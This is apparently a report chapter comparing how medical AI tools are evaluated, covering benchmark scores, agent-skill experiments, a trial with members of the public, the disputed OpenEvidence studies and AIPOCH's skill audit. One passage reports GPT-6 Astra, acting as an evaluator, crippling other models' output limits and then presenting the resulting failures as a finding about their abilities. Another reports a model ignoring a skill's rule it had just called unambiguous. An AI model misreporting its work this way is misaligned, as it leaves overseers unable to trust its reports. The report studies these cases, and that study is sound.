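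*Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, July 2026) tested the models on 157 closed questions, mostly multiple-choice or true/false. The weakest model got 151 right and the strongest 155. These scores are so close that they could hardly predict how the models would rank on any other task.

Two specialists, who did not know which model had written each answer, also rated all the answers, including those to 43 open questions. Kimi K2.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the same average for factual accuracy, 3.89 out of 5, but Kimi scored 4.69 for clinical reasoning and Doubao 4.36. Longer answers tended to get higher marks for reasoning, which may explain some of this gap. A buyer would still want to know about the difference, and the closed questions did not show it.

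The negative correlation between scores on MedQA and on the multi-passage questions in *FDARxBench* may arise because the latter require finding the right passages in a long document, which MedQA does not test. When the models had the whole drug document, they answered between 26% and 47% of these questions correctly, and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-5.2. When they had only the relevant passages, accuracy rose to between 65% and 82%, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding those passages. In a finished product, a search function may find them instead, so neither score would settle how well the product works.

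Chatrath and colleagues cite a related finding by Bedi and colleagues that, in systems made of several agents, better component scores did not reliably predict better overall accuracy.

A high score on general benchmarks does not guarantee usable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index, which combines many benchmarks.

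This is another poor result on a harder test, and it does not show whether the index ranks models in the right order. An earlier round, in October, offers a little evidence on that. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the round with an average of 65% each. On the index, GPT-6 Astra tied for first place and Fable 5.1 ranked lower (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But the round had only 11 tasks, so a few poor results could change a model's average considerably. The tasks, which included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, were also not medical.

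Some of the mistakes would still matter in medical research. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

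## Experiments that keep the model and change the skill, the software or the user

Experiments that keep the same model and change something above it are the most direct test of what a tool's developer has added. For a skill, the quantity to measure is the skill effect:

skill effect = pass rate with the skill − pass rate without it

The skill effect is a model's pass rate with a skill minus its pass rate without it. Both rates must come from the same model, in the same harness, on the same tasks. If a model passes 30% of the tasks alone and 45% with the skill, the skill effect is 15 percentage points.

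### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how curated skills affect performance. In the February 2026 version, they ran seven model-harness pairings on 84 tasks from 11 fields. Each pairing attempted every task five times with the skills and five times without, and a program checked the results. The skills had to apply to a whole class of tasks and could not contain the answer to any of them.

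The skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, and every pairing gained at least 13.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 27.7% of the tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without them. A buyer choosing between those two set-ups by their models' general scores would probably have picked the worse one for these tasks.

Healthcare showed the largest effect of any field, with the pass rate rising 51.9 points, from 34.2% to 86.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to specialised procedures that rarely appear in training data. A couple of tasks could account for much of the gain, because 84 tasks in 11 fields average fewer than eight per field. The current version of SkillsBench, with 87 tasks and 18 pairings, has no healthcare category. Its overall effect is almost the same as before, a rise from 33.9% to 50.5%.

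The benchmark may overstate the effect of a typical skill. Reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without skills to confirm that each task revealed something about the skills' value, which probably excluded many tasks where skills made no difference. The benchmark also had no control with an equal amount of irrelevant text. In the closest condition, the models wrote their own instructions before starting, which lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average.

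Skills made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, and three others named in the paper were between 11 and 15 points. Each task had 35 attempts per condition, so the standard error of the difference is about 12 points for a task that agents pass about half the time. The largest drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones could be.

Whether a skill helps or harms can depend on its text. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, turned records of earlier attempts into skills, some from five successful attempts and some from five failures. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 50.8% of SkillsBench tasks without a skill, 72.5% with skills made from successes and 45.0% with skills made from failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. The skills came from attempts at matched tasks, so the gains are probably larger than they would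 be on new tasks.

### The same skills with other models and harnesses

SkillsBench originally paired each model with its own maker's harness, so those results cannot separate the model's effect from the harness's. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in each of three harnesses on the 87 current SkillsBench tasks. It gave all nine pairings the same skills and told the agents to use them.

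| Model | Codex, without → with skills | OpenClaw, without → with skills | OpenCode, without → with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42% → 54% | 31% → 48% | 24% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% → 44% | 36% → 50% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2% → 7% | 3% → 17% | 13% → 25% |

The average effect of adding skills was positive in every case, from 4.6 to 19.5 points. But the better model depended on the harness. With skills, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by about ten points in Codex and trailed it by nearly five in OpenCode. Qwen was far behind both in every harness, so a general score would have been enough to rule it out, but not to choose between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

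On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some pairings and hurt others. That count is probably inflated, because Cheng and colleagues ran each task only three times per condition. If a pairing passes a task half the time with or without the skill, comparing three runs with it to three without it will show a false loss about 34% of the time and a false gain equally often.

The logs of individual runs give better evidence that some of these reversals are real. In one scheduling task, the skills favoured integer programming, an exact optimisation method, although the task also allowed simpler methods. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the timed-out runs, it set up the problem wrongly, corrected it, and then spent the remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills and harness.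 When its solver process stopped in one run, it switched to a simpler method and finished.

Stronger models may get more out of skills, but two striking results in *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exaggerate the evidence for this. Skills raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered that of Gemma-4-E4B, a much weaker model, by 8.8 on 103 tasks that the researchers selected largely because skills helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones there. Across all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, and the gains followed no clear pattern.

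In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on the 103 tasks, the agent broke a requirement that the skill already stated. Yang and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrite the skills to suit weak models, for instance by attaching a target and a completion condition to each instruction. Gemma's average score rose from 2.9% to 17.0%. A skill that an expert reviewer finds complete may therefore still be unusable for a particular model.

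In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), skills added 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures count a task as complete only if the agent meets every requirement. On individual requirements, all the models improved by similar amounts, between 5.1 and 7.4 points.

Arithmetic may explain much of the difference. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a skill raises the chance of meeting each one by six percentage points. A model that goes from 85% to 91% on each requirement goes from completing 20% of tasks to completing 39% (0.85¹⁰ and 0.91¹⁰). A model that goes from 70% to 76% goes from 3% of tasks to 6%. Somebody who has to redo the work after any error should care about whole tasks, but the stronger model's larger gain in completed tasks doesn't prove that it made better use of the skill.

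### Whether the agent opens the skill and follows it

In ordinary use, nobody tells the agent to open a skill, so it has to decide whether to do so from the skill's short description. *MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on 154 medical tasks, including clinical risk scores, abstract screening and the assessment of genetic variants. The study ran nine models, each in both Claude Code and Codex.

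The agents got 19.4% of the tasks right without a skill and 38.4% when the skill was available. They got 82.3% right when prompted to read the skill and carry out its steps.

Task selection partly created the 44-point gap between those last two figures. Of the 154 tasks, 113 came from public benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues included a benchmark task only if an agent had failed it on its own and passed it when told to use the skill. They present the set as a deliberately hard test and suggest that the problem may not be widespread in medical work.

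This selection affects the comparison between harnesses less, because both ran the same tasks. Without skills, their averages differed by less than one point. With a skill available but no instruction to use it, the average was 26.5% in Claude Code and 50.3% in Codex, and the difference reached 39 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents opened the skill in 12% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. The two harnesses also ranked the models less similarly with skills than without them, with a rank correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.90.

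In February, Li and colleagues had observed roughly the reverse, with agents in Claude Code using skills most and agents in Codex often acknowledging a skill and then ignoring it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the harnesses may not have changed. But a harness that loads skills reliably in one study may not do so in the next.

An agent can open a skill and still not follow it. One task required calculating the delta gap, which doctors use to interpret acid–base disorders, and the skill gave a specific rule for it. A model called Atria read the rule, described it as "unambiguous", and then submitted a plausible answer from the more familiar formula it had memorised. An auditor has to check the result to catch such an error, because a log showing that the agent opened the right file would not reveal it.

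Small edits to a skill can have large effects. Hua and colleagues used records of failed and successful runs to revise the skills for four kinds of task, adding 227 tokens (word fragments) on average. On 87 test tasks not used in the revision, GPT-5.5 improved by 33 points and GLM-5.2 went from 41.4% to 96.6%. For GLM-5.2, changing only the short description produced 85% of the gain. The revised skills also helped in all 12 combinations where the team moved them to another model or harness, so a well-written skill carries over to some extent.

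Each of those tasks came with the right skill, but an agent in real use may have to find it in a library. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillBuffBench* that results with hand-picked skills are an upper bound. Their design runs the same model and harness with no skill, with a hand-picked skill and with a whole library. The difference between the last two conditions measures how much performance agents lose by having to search. They have published the design but no results yet.

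Jiang and colleagues provide early evidence on skill libraries. As the number of available skills grew from 5 to 100, the share of intended skills among those the agents used (precision) fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success stayed stable, partly because related skills could also help. Low precision is not in itself cause for alarm for a buyer, but it makes an audit of one skill harder to apply, because the agent may be using a different one.

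Choosing a skill by its topic is also unreliable. For each of 23 tasks, Cheng and colleagues had a model pick the five most relevant skills from 37,596 published ones. One task involved laboratory results in mixed units. The top choice, a medical unit converter, needed the original unit of each value, which the agent had to work out first. The second choice, a tool for cleaning clinical data, had reference ranges for spotting values in the wrong unit.

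They then reordered the five candidates by how many of the task's required operations each one supported. This raised the first choice's pass rate by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the pairing. Each pairing made 69 attempts with its first-choice skill, so the improvement amounts to three or four extra passes, which is weak support for audits that only read a skill's text.

### A skill package for lung-cancer research

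Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked experts to judge research plans, which a program cannot check as easily as a calculation. The researchers gave six models one assignment, which was to use public data on gene activity to find a set of genes that predicts whether patients with non-small-cell lung cancer respond to immunotherapy. The models had to choose datasets, define the outcome, plan the statistics and say how they would validate the result.

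The study compared 9 outputs produced without skills and 12 produced with a package of medical research skills. Two experts, who did not know which was which, rated every output from 1 to 7. Average overall quality was 5.11 without skills and 5.50 with them, a difference of 0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.90).

The experts' ratings were too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion. Their ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the apparent benefit of the skills, and their agreement was no better than chance (ICC −0.15). Ratings of methodological quality showed a larger benefit (0.47, with an interval that excluded zero), but agreement on those was also poor (ICC 0.02).

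The two groups also contained different mixes of models, since three of the six models contributed one output without skills and two with them. Averaging the differences within each of the six models reduces the benefit to 0.33. These differences ranged from +1.25 for GPT-5.4 to −0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with only one or two outputs per model in each group. Reviewers with a biomedical background but no specialist expertise rated Kimi K2.6 higher with the skills by 1.68 points, while the experts saw no difference. The skills may have made its work look better organised without making it more sound.

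The outputs with skills came from OpenClaw, so the experiment also changed the agent software, and any benefit might come from that instead of the skills. Nobody checked whether the proposed genes made biological sense. All the researchers work for AIPOCH, which publishes the skill package, though they acknowledge these limits and call the study exploratory. The study shows how to set up such a comparison, but it is not evidence that the package works.

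### The same models with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) kept the models the same and changed who used them. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about everyday health problems, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

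The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
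|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be.

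The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Users also often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

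The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's score on them with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The MedQA score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some comparisons rest on few questions, only six for tinnitus, but the overall gap is too large to be explained by small samples.

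Simulated patients didn't predict real users' results well either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores across scenarios showed no relationship with theirs. For choosing the level of care, the relationship was weak. In 26 of 30 cases the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, while real people varied much more. An auditor who replaces users with a model could therefore approve a tool that real users can't use effectively.

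The trial has limits. It ran from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were not ill. The trial counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The chatbots were general models in a plain chat window. A product that interviews patients systematically might do better, but only a test with users could show that.

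### When an audit result lapses

An audit result applies to the particular combination of skill, model, harness and user that was tested. Suppose a review team audits a screening skill with GPT-5.5 in Codex and finds that it keeps 97% of the relevant abstracts. The team no longer knows what share the tool keeps if the vendor moves it to a harness where the agent rarely opens the skill, replaces the model, rewrites the skill's description, or gives the tool to clinicians who have never run a systematic review.

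Cheng and colleagues found a positive average effect in all nine pairings, so if a skill helps in an audit, it will probably help elsewhere too, at least on average. The pass rate, which people need to decide whether a tool is safe enough to use, is much less likely to hold elsewhere, since it ranged from 7% to 54% with the same skills.

An audit report or a quality score for a medical skill should state the versions of the model, harness and skill, and who used the tool. After a change, the auditor can rerun the original cases, as long as nobody has tuned the new version on them. Reruns are cheap when a program can mark the answers, but paying physicians to mark them is expensive. Tests with the public need not be prohibitively expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although staff and software cost extra.

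General scores are useful in the meantime because they are often available as soon as a new model comes out. If the new model scores much lower than the old one, a hospital has good reason to stop using the tool until somebody repeats the audit. A higher score is less reassuring, since the new model may not open or follow a skill that the old one handled well. The hospital also has to know that the model has changed, which vendors do not always announce.

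## Two physician-rated comparisons that reached opposite results

An audit result also depends on where the questions come from and how people score the answers. In June 2026 two research groups compared OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, with general models. In both studies physicians rated answers without knowing which system wrote them. They rated the general models higher in one study and OpenEvidence higher in the other.

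### General models ahead on a hospital's queries

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) first ran the comparison in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* without physicians. They gave 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench to OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI (a similar tool) and three general models. The version that *Nature Medicine* published on June 12, 2026 used newer general models and added 100 real clinical queries. They tested Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results, only on those queries.

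| System | MedQA (500 items) | HealthBench (500 items, out of 100) | Real queries (100, rated 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The benchmark scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) on Vishwanath's paper. The file contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

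On MedQA, Claude correctly answered only three more questions out of 500 than OpenEvidence did. The HealthBench gap was much larger. But on both benchmarks, the general models' answers dated from February 2026 and the clinical tools' answers from September and November 2025, so the comparisons used older versions of the clinical tools.

The real queries are better evidence because clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, typed them into the hospital's privacy-compliant version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three randomly assigned raters per answer. All 12 ranked the general models above the two clinical tools.

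The physicians found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is still below the general models' overall scores.

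The raters' notes on low-scoring answers suggest that the problem went beyond communication. The researchers sorted these notes into types of error. OpenEvidence's answers received 13 labels for disorganisation, but also 15 for incomplete clinical content and 12 for leaving out safety-critical information, compared with 3, 5 and 4 for Claude's. Notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide.

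### What the reviewers and the vendors objected to

One reviewer's main objection was that the HealthBench comparison was circular, because OpenAI had created the benchmark, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and another OpenAI model ranked first. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This is a weak remedy because those were the same three general models being tested. The researchers also accepted that the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence and HealthBench a supplement.

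The reviewer also pointed out that the general models might have seen the public test items in training. The 100 private queries are a good response to that objection, but they create another problem because they came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT product. Neither reviewer raised this in the second round.

A third objection was that the researchers queried the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, but typed questions to the clinical tools into a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may apply. They replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because layout and length are part of what a clinician gets. That choice is sensible for a buyer, but it leaves unclear how much of OpenEvidence's low clarity score came from its writing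 and how much from the interface.

The researchers did change other parts of the paper. They dropped their pooled comparison of two clinical tools with three general models, and limited their claim about the advantages of general models to "particular tasks". They also acknowledged that they had not assessed response times or the quality of citations. Citation quality matters because references are a large part of OpenEvidence's appeal. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that OpenEvidence gives better answers than frontier models partly because it supplies references and lays out its answers for clinicians.

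OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Spichak reports that the company alleged the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, who led the study, replied that the team had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's rules, and declined to comment further. If the allegation is true, the competing interest could have affected the choice of questions and scoring criteria more easily than the ratings, because the raters did not know which system they were scoring.

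The company's technical complaints were mostly about the two public benchmarks. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes its claims that models had already seen the questions and that HealthBench had marked one of its answers 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. Neither complaint applies to the physicians' ratings. Kucharski also recalls that OpenEvidence had earlier announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, and wonders whether the company would have called the exam unrepresentative if the tool had done badly.

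UpToDate criticised the study's sample as small and impossible to reproduce, with no rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their scoring criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions, so outsiders cannot check whether the queries suited one kind of system. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati published a critique in *Nature Medicine* titled *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*, which Zhao and colleagues cite as questioning the result because the benchmarks were too limited in scope. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, nevertheless considered the real queries the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi added that overall ratings by clinicians would favour general models because they write more fluently.

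### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' queries

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) appeared later the same month. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. Typical questions were how large a lung nodule has to be to count as a mass, and how soon after a birth to recheck blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes.

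The raters were 149 practising physicians from 36 states, who received questions from their own specialties. For each question, a physician saw two identically formatted answers and said which was better, and by how much, on five measures. This produced 1,156 comparisons. Two-thirds of the physicians were randomly assigned to see only the answer text, and the rest also saw the citations. The main analysis used the text-only group because citation style might reveal which company's system had produced an answer.

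The main result is a **win difference**:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons

The win difference runs from −100% to 100%, and ties count towards the total but not as wins or losses. For example, across both groups of physicians, raters judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. They rated the two about equal in the other 40%, so the win difference is 30.3 points. The figures below average each system's results against the other three, weighted equally.

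| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's lead of 24.7 points in accuracy (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8) reflects how often physicians preferred its answers, not how often any system's answers were correct. Four excellent systems or four poor ones could have produced the same results. Many of the preferences were slight, and the lead shrank to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better" or "much worse".

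For half of all ratings, physicians took about two minutes or less to read two full answers and make five judgments. That leaves little time to look anything up, so the accuracy ratings probably reflect what the physicians already knew.

Answer length explains some of the results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairings. Its accuracy win difference was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer, so brevity may explain much of its last-place finish. OpenEvidence led on every measure even when its answers were shorter.

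The company's part in the study deserves more suspicion. OpenEvidence helped to design the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. But none of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They specified the statistical analysis in advance, ran it without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings.

Between June 16 and 21, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. The rate was 1.6% among the tool's active users and 1.0% among physicians who had never had an account. Physicians who answer a survey from OpenEvidence may well think better of it than those who don't. This could affect the ratings only if they recognised its answers or preferred the kind of answer it gives, which is more likely among regular users. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was larger among users, at 33.8 points,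 but it was still 22.6 points among non-users. Familiarity with the product therefore seems to explain only part of the lead, unless the few non-users who took part were also unusual.

### Which differences could explain the reversal

| | Vishwanath and colleagues, real queries | Feng and colleagues, Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 queries to a hospital's GPT system | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
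| Raters | 12 physicians, no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Measures | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, utility, source quality, verifiability |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence | February 2026, through a browser | June 2026, through an API |
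| OpenEvidence's role | None | Helped plan data collection, ran the survey, paid raters |

Chance is a poor explanation for the opposite results, because both were well beyond what chance would produce. Physicians often disagreed about particular answers in both studies. In Feng and colleagues' study, weighted kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four measures and only 0.09 on verifiability. In the NYU study, a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.10 and 0.20. But averages over hundreds of ratings can be stable even when single ratings are not.

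Newer general models don't explain the opposite results either. Two of the three general models were newer in the study where they scored below OpenEvidence. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in both studies, and physicians rated it above OpenEvidence in one and below it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but this is hard to check because the company publishes no version number.

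The source of the questions may well explain the opposite results. Clinicians with several tools choose among them according to the task. Rodman told Spichak that OpenEvidence is the first choice for a simple evidence lookup, such as a drug dose, whereas a tricky case that needs a second opinion goes to a general model. If many doctors do the same, OpenEvidence's logs will contain a disproportionate share of questions it handles well, and a hospital's GPT logs a disproportionate share of questions that suit GPT. Each study would then have favoured the tool whose logs supplied its questions. Feng and colleagues also suggest this explanation. They left out follow-up questions and tasks such as summarising or translating, for which a clinician might well prefer a general chatbot.

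The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues shows that a change of task can greatly change OpenEvidence's ranking. They tested ten systems on short invented cases that stated the clinical question, and on real laboratory reports that left the system to work out what the problem was. OpenEvidence came seventh on the invented cases and first on the laboratory reports. The same automated grader marked both sets, and the researchers used OpenEvidence through its web interface throughout. However, the marking criteria differed between the two sets, all the material was in Chinese, and each system answered only once. Even so, a buyer who had seen only one of these rankings would have misjudged how OpenEvidence did on the other.

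The source of the questions cannot fully explain the opposite results, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 points on accuracy (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3). In the NYU study, it trailed GPT-5.2 by more than 25 points out of 100 on another sample of HealthBench questions.

The accuracy lead was 10.6 points smaller on HealthBench than on OpenEvidence's own queries. This difference is the best available estimate of how much OpenEvidence gained from using its own users' questions. However, treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 23 points, so the advantage could be large or absent.

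Something else must have contributed to the HealthBench reversal, most likely the scoring method. HealthBench answers earn points for items on a fixed list, and three language models were used to grade them. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study chose the better of two answers. A useful answer that lacks several listed items would score poorly on HealthBench but could still be the one physicians prefer. The use of language models as graders is probably not the main reason, because OpenEvidence also generally ranked first when Feng and colleagues used language models to compare pairs of answers. Age may also matter, since the OpenEvidence answers in the NYU study were about nine months older.

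The choice of measures also makes the two results look further apart than they are. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, which Feng and colleagues did not measure. Its largest lead in their study was in source quality, which the NYU physicians did not rate. In their replies to the reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to that of the other systems. A tool with sound content, good sources and poor organisation could therefore lose the first comparison and win the second. The results on completeness are harder to reconcile because both groups measured it. The NYU raters often complained that OpenEvidence's answers were incomplete, while Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred them on completeness by 30.9 points.

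Differences in API access could account for some of the gap in clarity. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API to avoid the formatting and truncation errors that can occur when copying text from the web page. The NYU researchers had no API access. Copying errors would produce disorganised text, but nobody has shown that they affected the NYU results.

### An experiment that would decide

As an inexpensive first step, the NYU physicians could use their own 1-to-4 scale to score a sample of Feng and colleagues' published answers. If the general models scored higher, the raters or the scoring method would explain the reversal. If OpenEvidence scored higher again, the explanation would have to be the questions, the access route or changes in OpenEvidence since February.

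A full test would vary the questions and the scoring method separately while holding everything else constant. It would use queries from the hospital's GPT system, queries from OpenEvidence, and questions that clinicians wrote down before deciding which tool to ask. The third set matters most because clinicians would not have chosen those questions for a particular tool. All the systems would answer in the same week, with the same kind of access. An organisation with no stake in the result would recruit physicians in the relevant specialties and randomly assign them to score answers singly or in pairs, using the same measures. If the winner changed with the source of the questions, routing would be the cause. If it changed with the scoring method, the buyer would have to decide which method better reflects what clinicians need.

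Such a study would not have to be very large. Suppose OpenEvidence leads Gemini by 15 points on one set of questions and is level with it on another, and physicians call 40% of the pairs a tie. If the comparisons are independent, about 400 comparisons per set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the sets. Feng and colleagues' physicians each completed about eight comparisons, and at that rate the two sets would take roughly 100 physicians.

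### Relying on one domain-specific test

Both studies used real clinical questions, blinded physicians and finished products, which meets many of the demands made by critics of exam scores. Yet a hospital would have had good reason to prefer a general model after reading only the first study, and equally good reason to choose OpenEvidence after reading only the second. Neither study is enough to choose between these products, because another competent test could reverse the decision.

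Exam scores do not settle the disagreement. The five systems in the NYU study ranked in the same order on MedQA as on the hospital's queries, although the differences among the three general models' ratings on those queries were not significant. Someone relying on MedQA would probably have wrongly expected OpenEvidence to lose the second comparison as well. MedQA scores can predict the ranking on one set of real questions but not on another, and they cannot be used to tell which set is more like a particular hospital's work.

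An earlier dispute shows how much a test's format can affect the results for the same product. Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of cases that needed emergency care. According to OpenAI, the researchers required a multiple-choice answer after a single message, and about 85% of the errors came from one scenario. When OpenAI's staff let the system reply freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently dangerous cases. OpenAI stands to benefit from that result, but a group at Macquarie University independently argued that the error rate depended heavily on the format.

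The most useful test for a hospital uses its own clinicians' questions, collected before anyone has chosen a tool, and scores the answers on the qualities the hospital is paying for. If the hospital has to rely on published audits, it should first check where the questions came from. An audit based on a vendor's own logs mostly shows how well the tool serves its existing users, but a hospital that wants to replace its general chatbot altogether would send the tool a different mix of questions.

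## How an audit of medical research skills works

AIPOCH, the company whose research skills Yao and colleagues tested, publishes 554 such skills. A study can recruit 149 physicians to compare four systems, but doing that for every skill would be impractical. According to AIPOCH's guide to the library, *Medical Research Agent Skills*, every skill goes through an audit called MedSkillAudit before release.

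MedSkillAudit is itself a skill, and Claude carries out most of the audit. Hou and colleagues tested version 1.0 in a paper from April 2026. The instruction file for version 1.1.0, AIPOCH's *Skill Auditor*, describes the steps in more detail. It lists changes only to the scoring rules, so the steps are probably the same in both versions.

### From a folder of files to a release tier

The audit starts with the skill's folder. A Python script handles the first three steps, and an agent running on Claude handles the rest.

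1. The structural gate checks whether the files are stable, consistent and secure enough to be worth testing.
2. The files receive a static score out of 100, based on 25 criteria worth four points each. Most of these come from general standards for software. (Some need judgement, such as whether the skill suits its purpose, so Claude probably helps here too.)
3. The script assigns the skill to one of five categories and works out whether it contains only instructions or also uses scripts or outside services.
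4. Claude writes three, five or seven test requests, depending on the skill's complexity. Every set has two ordinary requests and an edge case. A set of seven also has a request slightly outside the skill's purpose and an ambiguous or hostile one.
5. Claude runs the skill on each request.
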